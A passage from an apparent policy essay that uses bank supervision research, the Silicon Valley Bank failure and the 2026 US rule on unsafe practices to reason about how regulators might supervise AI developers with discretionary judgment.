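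Duflo and colleagues then modeled how the plants and the regulator behaved and simulated different policies. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. But they also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The experiment didn't test a simple rule, such as inspecting last year's worst polluters first, which might have worked as well as the regulator's choices or better.

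Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, come closer to comparing discretion with a rule. California's water regulators impose different penalties for violations that look alike on paper. Using a period when enforcement became stricter, the economists estimated each polluter's compliance costs and how much each regulator cared about violations. Differences in polluters' costs explained most of the variation in penalties, which could otherwise have been taken for favouritism. Their model predicts that forcing regulators to ignore these cost differences would make enforcement more expensive and reduce compliance by some polluters.

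That is the clearest result in favour of discretion over a uniform rule, but nobody took the discretion away, so the prediction depends on the model's assumptions about how regulators and polluters would behave without it. The violations were also measurable, and the regulators needed judgment only to set the penalty.

Where a rule covers nearly everything that matters, judgment may have little to add. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) tested the enforcement of water conservation rules in Fresno, California. Some households were still inspected in person, while smart meters automatically detected violations at others. Automation raised the share of households punished from 0.1 to 14 percent and reduced violations by 17 percent. A city can reduce lawn watering without having inspectors judge each household's attitude to water.

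### Work that nobody measures

English schools offer a better test of the multitask problem, because teachers paid by test scores were Holmstrom and Milgrom's original example. Hussain (2022) explains that England's school inspectors look at test scores but also watch lessons before they judge a school. They publish their verdicts, and a school that fails may face more frequent and intensive inspections.

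Hussain (2015), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector*, found that a failing verdict from inspectors led to higher test scores in primary schools. He looked for signs that the schools had gamed the tests, as schools under purely test-based systems often do, and found none. In an earlier version of the study, the verdicts also helped to distinguish better schools from worse ones after he accounted for the usual data about them. Inspectors who watch lessons can presumably tell teaching from drilling, and because they arrive at very short notice, schools have little time to stage lessons for them.

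This is encouraging, because adding judgment seems to have prevented some of the damage that a metric can do. But the gains Hussain measured were still in test scores, and we can't tell from those whether teachers also did more to encourage curiosity, or did less of it while teaching arithmetic honestly and well.

In a later paper, *The impact of subjective school ratings on principal compensation and turnover*, Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj (2026) found that a worse rating affected head teachers' pay and departures much more than an improved one did. Banks likewise change their behaviour more after unexpectedly harsh ratings than after unexpectedly lenient ones. Both results fit MacLeod's prediction that subjective evaluation mostly singles out the worst performers.

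Two of the banking studies hint at effects beyond what supervisors can check. Granja and Leuz found the largest increases in lending at institutions that changed their management practices, and a capital rule can't require such changes. Gaul, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied a programme in which American supervisors examine individual large loans, chosen partly at random. Banks had been rating their own loans too favourably. An examination made a bank's ratings less inflated, including those of other loans in its portfolio. The researchers interpret this as learning. Firms at least changed their behaviour where the supervisor hadn't looked, although a loan rating can still be checked later.

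An experiment with state employees in China deals most directly with hard-to-measure work. Their jobs are varied and vaguely defined, so superiors evaluate them by judgment, and employees can spend time winning over the evaluator instead of doing useful work. *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (VoxDev, 2022) reports that when employees were unsure who would evaluate them, they did less of this and performed significantly better. So the design of a subjective evaluation can change how people do hard-to-measure work. But everyone in the comparison faced a subjective evaluation, so the experiment can't show whether having one is better than having none.

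The result also suggests that if an AI regulator left final verdicts to a central committee, as the Federal Reserve does with large banks' ratings, a developer would gain less by charming the team it met every week. But the committee would know less about the developer than the team did.

### What researchers can't wait for

All of these studies depend on outcomes that someone could eventually measure: bad loans, bank failures, emissions and test scores. They have to, because researchers can't show that supervision increased some kind of effort without a sign of the increase. If that sign were available immediately and hard to manipulate, a regulator could write it into a rule and would have less need for judgment.

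Banking researchers get around this by waiting to see which banks fail. Nobody could measure in 1984 how carefully a thrift in Arkansas assessed its property loans, but a few years later some thrifts had failed and others hadn't. Discussing Kandrac and Schlusche's paper at a conference, Manela (2018) pointed out that risk is hard to measure and that they had relied on property lending beforehand and failures afterwards. Failure is a useful outcome because it reflects everything a bank did, including work that no examiner could write into a rule, but researchers can't tell from it which part of the supervision helped.

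Waiting for outcomes works for banks because they fail fairly often and the government records what each failure costs. Suppose that an unsupervised AI developer had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that good supervision halved it. By a standard formula, a study comparing supervised and unsupervised developers would need about 4,700 company-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With five developers in each group, the study would take about 940 years and require dozens of catastrophes.

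So a lack of direct evidence that supervision prevents AI catastrophes would mean very little, since such evidence would be missing whether or not supervision worked. Researchers would have to study lesser events, such as break-ins during tests or safeguards left off by mistake. These are informative only if the habits that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones, but the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had green ratings while its reactor lid corroded. Counts of reported incidents can also mislead, because they rise when a supervisor makes developers more candid.

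Banking supervisors have also had many bank failures to learn from. An examiner who misjudges a bank's managers may find out within a few years, and so may the colleagues who train the next examiner. An AI supervisor who misjudged Birch might never find out, because Birch would probably avoid a catastrophe over the next few years anyway. The supervisor could grow more confident with every quiet year, even if those judgments were poor.

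Researchers could learn faster by planting problems whose answers they already know. With permission from a few senior executives, they could insert a few misleading test results into a developer's records and see whether anyone investigated. The supervisor would have to ignore the findings when judging the developer, or companies would start training staff to spot the planted results. If staff at supervised developers investigated more of these results than staff at other developers, that would be better evidence of unmeasured effort than anything in the bank studies, at least for the kinds of problem the researchers thought to plant.

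## Why do supervisors see problems and fail to act?

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved notices from its examiners when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. Like the inspectors who logged rust and clogged filters at Davis-Besse, its supervisors had seen many of the warning signs. They notified the bank but didn't make it fix the problems in time.

Supervisors can reward unmeasurable effort only if they act on what they see. If Birch can collect warnings for years with few consequences, Alder gains little by avoiding them, however perceptive the supervisor is.

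### What the examiners knew

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. About 94 percent of the deposited money was above the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose sharply in 2022, those bonds lost value. The bank didn't have to count the losses against its capital as long as it kept the bonds, but it could keep them only if its depositors stayed.

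On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March, when customers were waiting to withdraw another $100 billion.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review seven weeks later, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, an internal watchdog, followed in September with the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The table draws on both. ("Liquidity" here means the bank's ability to find cash when customers want it.)

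| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Deposits came mainly from venture capital and private equity firms and could leave quickly | Issued an MRA, but gave liquidity the top grade of 1 |
| February 2021 | Serious weaknesses in managing technology | Told the bank to expect an enforcement action, then dropped it |
| May 2021 | Growth was outpacing risk management | Kept the overall grade at 2 and liquidity at 1 |
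| November 2021 | Basic flaws in the bank's preparations for a cash shortage | Issued six notices, but postponed new ratings |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three urgent notices |
| July 2022 | The bank failed its own test of whether it had enough cash for a crisis | Issued no notice |
| August 2022 | The same weaknesses in management | Cut the overall grade to 3 and liquidity to 2 |
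| November 2022 | The bank's interest-rate model was unreliable | Issued an MRA and planned a downgrade, but didn't tell the bank about the downgrade |

After August 2022 the supervisors also planned to have the bank sign an agreement to fix its management. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, they spent more than seven months preparing it, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

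The bank's treatment of its own risk models should have worried supervisors most. One model estimated how much value the bank would lose if interest rates rose, by comparing how long its bonds would run with how long its deposits were likely to stay. The bank had exceeded its own limit on this measure on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed the model to assume that depositors would stay longer. This lowered the reported risk, but the bank still held the same bonds and deposits. In the same period it removed hedges against rising rates.

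The bank did something similar with its cash test, which showed at the end of August 2022 that the bank would be about $18 billion short after thirty days of stress. In October the bank adopted milder assumptions, which reduced the cash the test required by about $13 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to assess them the following year.

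The reviewers could not establish from the bank's papers or from interviews why its managers had made those changes. Supervisors didn't need to know the reason in order to act, although a court might have. They waited even though they could see that a bank short of cash had rewritten its test instead of finding more cash.

### Why they waited

A new and larger team took over supervision of the bank in 2021. It found basic flaws within months, but the previous team had just rated the bank satisfactory, and the new team doubted it could reasonably reverse that rating so soon. Officials in Washington let the team postpone the ratings by six months to gather more evidence. The bank was also making good profits, which somewhat reassured the supervisors about its management.

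Staff interviewed for the Federal Reserve's review also repeatedly said that leaders had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required this. The review acknowledges that the effect of this pressure on Silicon Valley Bank is hard to judge, and Barr, who led the review, had an obvious interest in blaming an approach that began before he took office. But an official similarly told the Federal Reserve OIG that, after Congress loosened the law in 2018, the message was to supervise banks of this size much less intensively.

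The earlier team was small, and a formula guided how it spent its time. The formula recommended 50 hours on liquidity in 2020 and 2,880 on the bank's loans. The Federal Reserve had designed the formula for much smaller banks, and staff disagreed about whether they could depart from it. One staff member called its recommendations "a detrimental handcuff". The team spent more hours than the formula suggested, but its total hours fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, while the bank's assets rose from almost $70 billion to over $100 billion.

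A trade group for large banks made a different complaint in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023). It argued that examiners had issued notices without setting priorities or focusing on the risks that sank the bank. The list of open notices supports this, since only seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest rates and about half concerned technology, data or suppliers. The new team considered a thorough examination of interest-rate risk for 2022 but put it off until 2023 to deal with governance and liquidity first.

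Silicon Valley Bank therefore complicates the case for supervisory judgment. Its supervisors were right about the weak board and poor internal audit, which no metric captures well, but they gave too little attention to bond losses that anyone could calculate. The bank reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but by Tarullo's account it would have reported about minus $3 billion if it had valued its bonds at market prices. A better capital rule would have exposed the problem without any supervisory judgment.

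### The trouble with studying failures

Tarullo warns against condemning supervision based on cases like this one. The public usually learns what supervisors did only after a bank fails, so it rarely hears about the banks they saved. Decisions that were difficult but reasonable at the time also look foolish to readers who know the outcome. And investigators choose which facts to report, sometimes to protect or blame particular offices.

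He still thinks there is a general problem. Three of the country's 30 largest banks failed within two months in 2023, and the official reports on them repeat much of the Federal Reserve's criticism of itself after the 2008 financial crisis. If the same faults survive a crisis and the reforms that follow it, he argues, the cause probably lies in supervisors' incentives.

### Only one side complains

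The first part of Tarullo's explanation is political. Most regulation has supporters as well as opponents: workers want safe factories, and people who live beside a river want it clean. But in good times hardly anyone wants banks to lend less. In January 2006, American bank supervisors proposed guidance on the risks of lending against commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties attacked it at a hearing that September, saying it would hurt economic growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next few years, and many had lost heavily on such loans.

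Supervision is also easier to criticise for being too strict than too lenient. A bank that thinks an examiner has gone too far knows what happened, and can complain to the examiner's superiors or a friendly member of Congress. If the examiner misses a flaw in the bank's risk model, outsiders are unlikely to find out, and the bank has no reason to mention it. The agency's leaders have nearly the same difficulty, because the examiner's reports can't include problems the examiner didn't notice.

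Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses were an exception, since financial analysts knew about them. But unlike people beside a polluted river, the analysts had no particular reason to alert the regulator. The depositors, who did stand to lose money, mostly overlooked the losses until the bank announced that it needed capital.

The third difficulty is delay. A flawed model may do no harm until a recession, and by then the examiner who approved it may have moved on. Supervisors therefore get little feedback on their mistakes, but they hear complaints about strictness immediately.

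Much of this would apply to AI. If a supervisor held up Alder's release without good reason, Alder could complain the same day. If the supervisor accepted Birch's poor explanation of a strange test result, perhaps only a few Birch employees would know. The political pressure could be less one-sided, because many Americans already want AI to develop more slowly. But a supervisor won't learn from general public concern about AI that Birch stopped investigating the result too early.

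### How priorities become checklists

Leaders who can't watch their examiners try to direct them in other ways. In Tarullo's account, even leaders who want tough supervision can end up discouraging the judgment they need:

1. Leaders see a risk building up across many banks and reasonably make it a priority.
2. The agency adds it to the existing priorities and sets up a process to confirm that examiners have covered each one.
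3. Examiners work through the list, because promotions and good assignments depend on carrying out the leaders' policies.
4. An examiner who notices something odd that isn't on the list has to take time from something that is. Superiors may also reject the concern, and if the bank hears of this, it may start ignoring the examiner.
5. If an unlisted problem later brings down the bank, the examiner can at least point out that the list was complete.

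Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether the fear of being blamed for a bank's failure outweighs their reasons not to act. They have generally replied that a failure is unlikely and far off, whereas they would face consequences immediately for departing from their leaders' priorities.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose an examiner thinks an unlisted problem has a 2 percent chance of making the bank fail, and expects blame for the failure to hurt ten times as much as a rebuff from superiors. Even if raising the concern would remove all the blame, it is worth the risk to the examiner's career only if the chance of a rebuff is below 20 percent. The harm to the public affects this calculation only if the examiner cares about it for its own sake.

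The same list can make supervisors too demanding. Examiners may issue notices about trivial matters to show that they have covered a priority, or insist that every bank adopt the same "best practice". So a bank can fairly complain about petty demands while its supervisors overlook a serious problem.

This is the multitask problem again, with the supervisor as the worker. The agency can measure whether an examiner has covered the list, but it can't easily measure curiosity. If it rewards examiners for covering the list, they will be less curious. An AI agency that gave its supervisors a standard set of questions for every developer would risk the same result, and Birch would soon learn the questions.

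Leaders can weaken supervision more easily than they can strengthen it. They can require more evidence before each enforcement action without changing the published rules. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation" because few outsiders will notice.

### Forbearance

Supervisors sometimes know that a firm is in serious trouble and let it carry on. In the 1980s, American regulators kept many insolvent savings and loan associations open. The owners had little left to lose, and insured depositors had no reason to withdraw their money, so the associations could keep making risky investments with deposits that the government guaranteed. The delays increased the eventual cost to taxpayers.

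The economist Edward Kane attributed the delays to the regulators' self-interest. Closing an association meant admitting that its supervision had failed, so an official who hoped for a well-paid job after government would prefer to leave the closure to a successor. Tarullo accepts that such incentives existed but thinks Kane's account is incomplete. Congress also pressed regulators not to close associations, and some supervisors didn't recognise the danger until late. Most supervisors had no power to order a closure, and many may never have wanted a job in finance.

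Kane's theory also explains inaction better when a firm is visibly failing than when it looks healthy, as Silicon Valley Bank did to most of its supervisors. Since 1991, an inspector general has had to investigate any bank failure that costs the deposit insurance fund more than a threshold, now $50 million. The prospect of an investigation should give examiners a reason to be strict early, but apparently not a strong one.

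Part of the theory does fit the bank, because its new supervisors hesitated to contradict a colleague's recent rating. An AI supervisor could have a stronger reason to hesitate. If the supervisor had approved Birch's last model and then found a flaw in the company's safety work, acting on the flaw would invite questions about that approval. Waiting can be right, since a firm may need time to make a good repair, but a supervisor who approved the model is badly placed to judge how much time is reasonable.

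### Two kinds of capture

A more familiar explanation is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firms' interests over the public's. In material capture, officials favor the firms because they expect something in return, such as a job. In cultural capture, they do so because they have come to see the world as the firms do, perhaps without noticing.

James Kwak developed the second idea in "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis" (2013). He suggested that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they regard as members of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. All three could affect AI supervision, because a supervisor might have studied with Alder's researchers, might admire their work and might meet them at conferences.

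Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from learning. An examiner who adopts a bank's view after a year inside it may have lost independence or may have learned that the bank was right. The examiner behaves the same way in either case, and the closeness that creates the risk of capture is also how a supervisor acquires soft information.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled material capture in "The Politics of Government Decision-Making" (1991). In their model, Congress relies on an agency to find out whether a firm's costs are low. A low-cost firm profits if Congress doesn't know, so it will reward the agency for hiding the evidence. The reward could be a bribe, a future job or simply a quiet life for the officials. If the agency's silence is worth R to the firm, and a favour worth $1 to an official costs the firm 1 + t dollars to provide, the firm can offer favours worth up to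 R/(1 + t) to the official.

Congress can outbid the firm by rewarding officials at least that much for revealing the evidence. It can also reduce R, so the firm gains less from silence. Laffont and Tirole find that the risk of collusion is a reason to reduce the firm's stake by giving it weaker incentives than would otherwise be best.

This is a reason to let less depend on an official's opinion in discretionary supervision. In the earlier worked example, Alder did the unmeasured work only because a good verdict was worth $15 million. The verdict is worth just as much to Birch, which hasn't done the work. If favours cost Birch twice what they are worth to the official, it could offer favours worth $7.5 million to the official, far more than any agency could offer. Cutting the value of the verdict to $5 million would make corruption less attractive, but Alder would then stop doing the work.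 The danger may be even greater than the model implies, because its officials can hide evidence but can't invent it, whereas a supervisor can make an opinion either more or less favourable than the evidence supports.

### Is there evidence of capture?

The evidence is fairly reassuring on whether regulators go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators through their published CVs. More regulators moved to banks when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks were rewarding leniency. The researchers concluded that banks were hiring people who understood the rules, an explanation they call "regulatory schooling". Tarullo finds this more plausible than a trade of favours. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues also found no sign that hopes of a bank job explained why state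 examiners were more lenient than federal ones.

Broad patterns in hiring can't show how a particular examiner treated a future employer. Regulators whose main asset is their knowledge of complicated rules may also have a reason to keep the rules complicated.

The evidence on culture is less comforting, although it comes mostly from interviews. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report said that examiners deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up, and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. One employee told him they had seen capture within weeks of starting the job. The New York Fed didn't publish the report, which became public through the official inquiry into the crisis. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank also blamed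 a "consensus-driven environment".

An examiner who is afraid to speak up may fear a superior more than the banks, which isn't the same as being captured by them. The result for the public may be similar, but the remedy is different. Moving that examiner to another bank wouldn't help if the same superior still decided which findings went forward.

Between 2017 and 2020, GAO reviewed the protections against capture at the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller's office and the FDIC. It found that each had relevant policies but could do more to reduce the risk. The reviews can't establish how often capture happens, because they tested only the agencies' protections.

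Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. Banks elect six of the nine directors of each regional Reserve Bank, but Federal Reserve policy bars directors from supervisory matters. The Federal Reserve OIG heard of no case in which the chief executive had influenced the bank's supervision. When supervisors discussed downgrading the bank, senior officials considered removing the chief executive from the board but decided against it, partly because the removal might have revealed the confidential rating. Secrecy is supposed to help supervisors get candid information, but here it made it harder for them to deal with an apparent conflict of interest.

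### Do the safeguards work?

Wills recommends several ways to protect AI supervisors from capture, most of them taken from banking. Each has drawbacks, and there is little evidence that they work.

Rotating supervisors between firms helps prevent them from becoming attached to a firm, but some knowledge is lost and informal promises become less reliable. At Silicon Valley Bank, one supervisory team gave the bank's liquidity the top grade in May 2021, and by November its replacement had found six serious flaws in the same area. The new team also had more experience of large banks and better examination procedures, so the improvement may have had little to do with its being new to the bank. It also needed time to learn about the bank, and then hesitated to overrule its predecessors.

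A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they can work for a firm they supervised. American law requires senior bank examiners to wait one year. The wait removes the most direct material temptation, but it doesn't stop supervisors from coming to share a firm's outlook. It also makes recruitment harder, which could be a serious problem in AI, where the companies employ many of the people who know enough to supervise them. If Lucca and colleagues are right that firms hire regulators for their expertise, and officials seldom trade leniency for a job, a long ban would deter able candidates while preventing little misconduct.

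Horizontal reviews make examiners less dependent on one firm's account of itself, but they follow a timetable and leave less time to study each firm in depth. In early 2023, before Silicon Valley Bank failed, a horizontal review provisionally concluded that the bank's cash test was inadequate and deserved an urgent notice. The method worked, but the Federal Reserve's record suggests that supervisors had put off acting in 2022 partly to wait for the review. Comparing ratings across banks was less useful. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the group that compared them in January 2023 had no concerns about the ratings proposed for Silicon Valley Bank. Tarullo reports that Federal Reserve supervisors have needed specific approval for any horizontal examination since April 2026.

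When agencies overlap, a firm has to win over two supervisors instead of one. The best evidence for overlap is that federal examiners were stricter than state examiners with the same banks. But California's regulator examined Silicon Valley Bank jointly with the San Francisco Fed and agreed to the same generous ratings. Two agencies seem to help more when they form their opinions separately. That would take more of a developer's time and make candour riskier, because Alder would have to trust both agencies to treat an admission fairly.

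Outside reviewers can embarrass a lax agency, but they need access to confidential files and usually arrive after the damage is done. Reviewers who are too close to the agency may not be independent, which is also a worry with evaluators who depend on AI companies for access. From 2019 to 2022, staff at the Federal Reserve Board rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of regional and large banks as "Strong" or "Effective" every year. In 2022 they praised the Silicon Valley Bank team's "superior ability". The same Board staff helped decide the ratings of large banks, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

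GAO has proposed clearer procedures for escalating a concern. In Tarullo's version, the agency would specify who reviews an examiner's request and by what date, so that an investigator could later see who had failed to act. He expects modest benefits, because the record would cover only the concerns that someone dared to raise. An outside reviewer could also check a random sample of firms that haven't failed, so that lessons don't come only from disasters. This might also reveal problems that an examiner had missed.

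The last safeguard is a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. The Federal Reserve's surveillance team, which studied data from many banks, came close to this role. In June 2022 the team named Silicon Valley Bank's parent company as one of the firms with the largest unrecognised losses, and put it on a watch list. It kept warning about rising rates that autumn. In February 2023, supervisory staff told the Board of Governors that the losses had reached 110 percent of the bank's capital by the previous autumn. The bank's own supervisors didn't change course. Two months after the June warning, they wrote that its large holdings of cash and bonds offset some of the risk from its rapid growth.

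The surveillance team was right and had little to fear from the bank, but nobody was required to respond to it. Tarullo suggests giving part of the team's role to an AI system, which would search confidential records for signs of trouble. Supervisors would have to investigate each warning and record their decision, and any superior who overruled them would have to do the same. The system would have no career to protect, so it could keep raising unwelcome concerns. He admits the idea is speculative. The system could also give examiners one more list to work through, especially if most of its early warnings were false.

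## Is open-ended supervisory judgment compatible with the rule of law?

Banks and their lawyers have long complained that supervisors have too much power and answer to nobody for how they use it. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025) quotes Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve from 2017 to 2021, as saying that discretionary supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". After Silicon Valley Bank failed, by contrast, most critics complained that its supervisors had been too slow to use their powers.

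The case for supervision depends on letting officials act on things they couldn't prove in court, so a firm may fairly ask how it could defend itself.

### Advice that works as an order

Tarullo (2022), in *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law*, imagines a bank that relies on an outside firm's computer model to estimate losses on its loans. The Federal Reserve has published 21 pages of non-binding guidance on such models. Its examiners find that nobody has updated the model to reflect recent defaults, and they issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA) that cites the guidance. A few months later, having seen little progress, they lower the bank's management and overall grades. The bank may now be unable to complete a merger, although nobody has accused it of breaking a law.

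Tarullo thinks the examiners acted properly, but the example also shows why banks object. Some federal courts require an agency to seek public comment on guidance that is binding in practice, but they apply the test so inconsistently that he can't say with confidence how this bank would fare. An MRA probably isn't the kind of final decision that courts review. In 2012 an appeals court held that the amount of capital a bank needs is left to the agency's discretion. Another court suggested in 2017 that banks might be able to challenge other parts of a rating, but Tarullo expects few to benefit. Judges would defer to examiners on technical questions, and the low grade might stay in force during the case.

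Since 1994 the law has also required the agencies to hear appeals themselves. The official who hears an appeal can't report to the one who made the decision, and the agency must protect the bank from retaliation. A bank that wins may still face the same examiners the following year.

Banks also complain that they can't predict what examiners will want. After the 2008 crisis, some objected that examiners had downgraded them over matters nobody had raised before, or because expectations had risen since the last examination. In *Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, Parajon Skinner (2024) added that the Federal Reserve's supervisors had no legal duty to present evidence when deciding what was "safe and sound".

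### Reputation risk and closed accounts

The most serious charge is that officials can use supervisory discretion against people they dislike. The American dispute centres on "reputation risk", the chance that a bank will lose customers or funding because of bad publicity. The risk can be real, but Tarullo points out that almost anything a bank does can attract criticism, so an official can use reputation risk as a pretext.

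In 2011 the FDIC published a list of businesses it associated with risky payments, including payday lenders and sellers of tobacco and ammunition. Payday lenders later sued, alleging that regulators were pressing banks to close the lenders' accounts, and the FDIC settled in 2019. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC wrote to some banks asking them to pause their cryptocurrency business or not to expand it. Its inspector general found that the agency hadn't told the banks how long its review would take or what would end it.

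The Supreme Court considered a starker allegation in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). The gun-rights group said New York's financial regulator had told insurers at Lloyd's that she would overlook some of their violations if they stopped doing business with the group. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the group's freedom of speech. The case is uncomfortable for supporters of discretionary supervision, because they also want supervisors to use leniency as a reward, in their case for good work.

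Officials can also push in the other political direction. In 2018 Citigroup restricted its business with some gun retailers, and gun-rights groups and at least two senators objected. Tarullo imagines regulators responding by telling banks that refusing to serve a lawful industry was itself a reputation risk. He thinks this would be an abuse of supervision, and that an agency that wants such a policy should propose a rule and defend its legal authority in public.

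It is hard to know how often supervisors have caused banks to close accounts. Banks also close accounts because a customer is unprofitable or suspected of money laundering, and they seldom explain why. Since supervisory communications are confidential, a customer usually can't find out whether an examiner was involved. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to remove reputation risk from their guidance and examination manuals.

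An AI supervisor would face more of this temptation than a bank examiner, because AI models answer political questions. An official who disliked a model's answers could cite them as evidence of a poor safety culture, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the concern was sincere.

### What firms gain from discretion

Secrecy protects a bank by keeping an examiner's criticisms from its depositors. But the bank generally may not disclose the criticisms either, so it can't complain publicly about an unfair demand.

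Courts still review the heaviest sanctions. An agency must normally hold a formal hearing before it imposes a cease-and-desist order, and the bank can then challenge the order in court. This protects banks against ruinous penalties, but it does less for a bank that gives in early because it needs approval for a merger.

The best argument for discretion is that some work doesn't suit detailed rules. In "Rules Versus Standards" (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes a rule, which settles what is allowed before anyone acts, from a standard, which leaves some of that to be settled afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply, so rules make more sense for conduct that happens often in similar circumstances.

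Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs almost nothing to write but $60,000 to apply to each case. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 40 cases. A regulator overseeing thousands of banks could reach that number in weeks. With five AI developers and one case each per year, it would take eight years, by which time the rule would probably be obsolete.

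Kaplow also observes that a standard can become more like a rule as courts decide cases under it. Confidential supervision largely prevents this. If a supervisor privately tells Alder that a three-week delay was sensible, Birch learns nothing from the decision.

If supervisors had no discretion, firms might also face harsher rules. Tarullo argues that if regulators couldn't supervise how banks use AI to make lending decisions, they would have to write a rule, and a precise one might ban useful models or make every bank hold more capital. So a well-run bank may be better off with an examiner who can see that it is careful, provided the examiner is competent and fair.

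### The American turn against discretion

American regulators have largely sided with the banks in the past year. In August 2026, the Comptroller's office (OCC) and the FDIC issued a joint rule covering about 3,700 institutions, which took effect on 2 November. According to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026), it is the first regulation to define an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual legal ground for acting against a bank that has broken no specific rule.

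Congress never defined the phrase. Some courts relied on a description that a regulator, John Horne, gave Congress in 1966. Under his test, a practice was unsafe if it was imprudent and its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The new rule requires that material harm be *likely* or have already happened. It also limits MRAs, as the table shows.

| Finding | What examiners need | What follows |
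|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Objective facts that reveal a weakness | The bank may ignore it |
| MRA | Imprudent conduct that has caused material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to, or an actual violation of banking law | The bank must correct the problem |
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent conduct that has caused material financial harm or is likely to | The agency may seek a formal order or penalty |

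A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund can substitute for financial harm to the bank. Damage to a bank's reputation doesn't count unless it affects the bank's finances.

Examiners can't turn an observation into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it for years. They can't ask for a plan to fix the weakness, or even track whether the bank has chosen to fix it. But they can use the underlying facts to support a lower rating, so a bank that ignores an observation still takes some risk.

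In the Federal Register (2026), the regulators say the change is meant to set a consistent national standard, give directors more freedom to use their business judgment, and focus examiners on the risks most likely to cause a bank to fail. The OCC expects its banks to save more than $100 million a year because they will receive fewer MRAs.

The new definition reduces examiners' power to act, but banks still have to guess how examiners will interpret it. The regulators refused to put a number on "likely" or "material", to list the accepted standards of prudence, or to create a safe harbour (a set of practices that would protect any bank that followed them). They left these questions to examiners' judgment, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning".

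### Can a process fail before the money does?

As with the CAMELS changes, critics of the rule warned that weak procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble and that banks might neglect their controls. The regulators replied that the critics hadn't shown this link and that it didn't match the regulators' own supervisory experience. They also said examiners could still issue an MRA over a poor process if it met the new test.

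The regulators argue that the rule would have allowed an MRA at Silicon Valley Bank, because in 2022 supervisors could reasonably have foreseen a sharp rise in interest rates. That is probably right, but the bank already had many notices, and the new rule doesn't require examiners to follow them up quickly. Supporters of the rule might answer that some of the bank's notices about technology, data or suppliers might not have met the new test, which would have left more time for the important ones.

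The critics have a stronger case on dangers that are unlikely but catastrophic. Suppose a careless practice gives a bank a 2 percent chance of failing each year. Few people would call the failure likely, but a supervisor who saw the practice at 50 banks should expect about one failure a year. The rule's test for MRAs is looser than "likely", though the regulators say speculative concerns don't qualify.

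The difficulty would be worse in AI. Birch might raise the chance of a disaster from 0.1 to 0.2 percent by closing its investigation early. That increase could matter enormously to the public, but an examiner could hardly say that disaster was likely or even reasonably to be expected. A regulator that adopted this test for AI would lose most of its power over the unmeasured work that supervision is meant to reward.

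### Changes at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but has moved in the same direction. It rates the parent companies of large banks on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Until November 2025, a company lost its "well managed" status if it received a "deficient-1", the second-lowest grade, on any of these. It now keeps the status unless it receives two "deficient-1" grades or a single "deficient-2", as Bloomberg Government's *Fed Makes It Easier for Banks to Get ‘Well Managed’ Rating* (2025) explains.

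A company can now be deficient in governance, the component that depends most on supervisors' judgment, without losing any of the legal privileges of being well managed. The board approved the change that allows this by six votes to one, Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) reported. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, argued that a company's overall condition should matter more than "isolated deficiencies in a single component", according to Mondaq. Barr (2025) dissented, warning that the change would weaken oversight and make the banking system more vulnerable.

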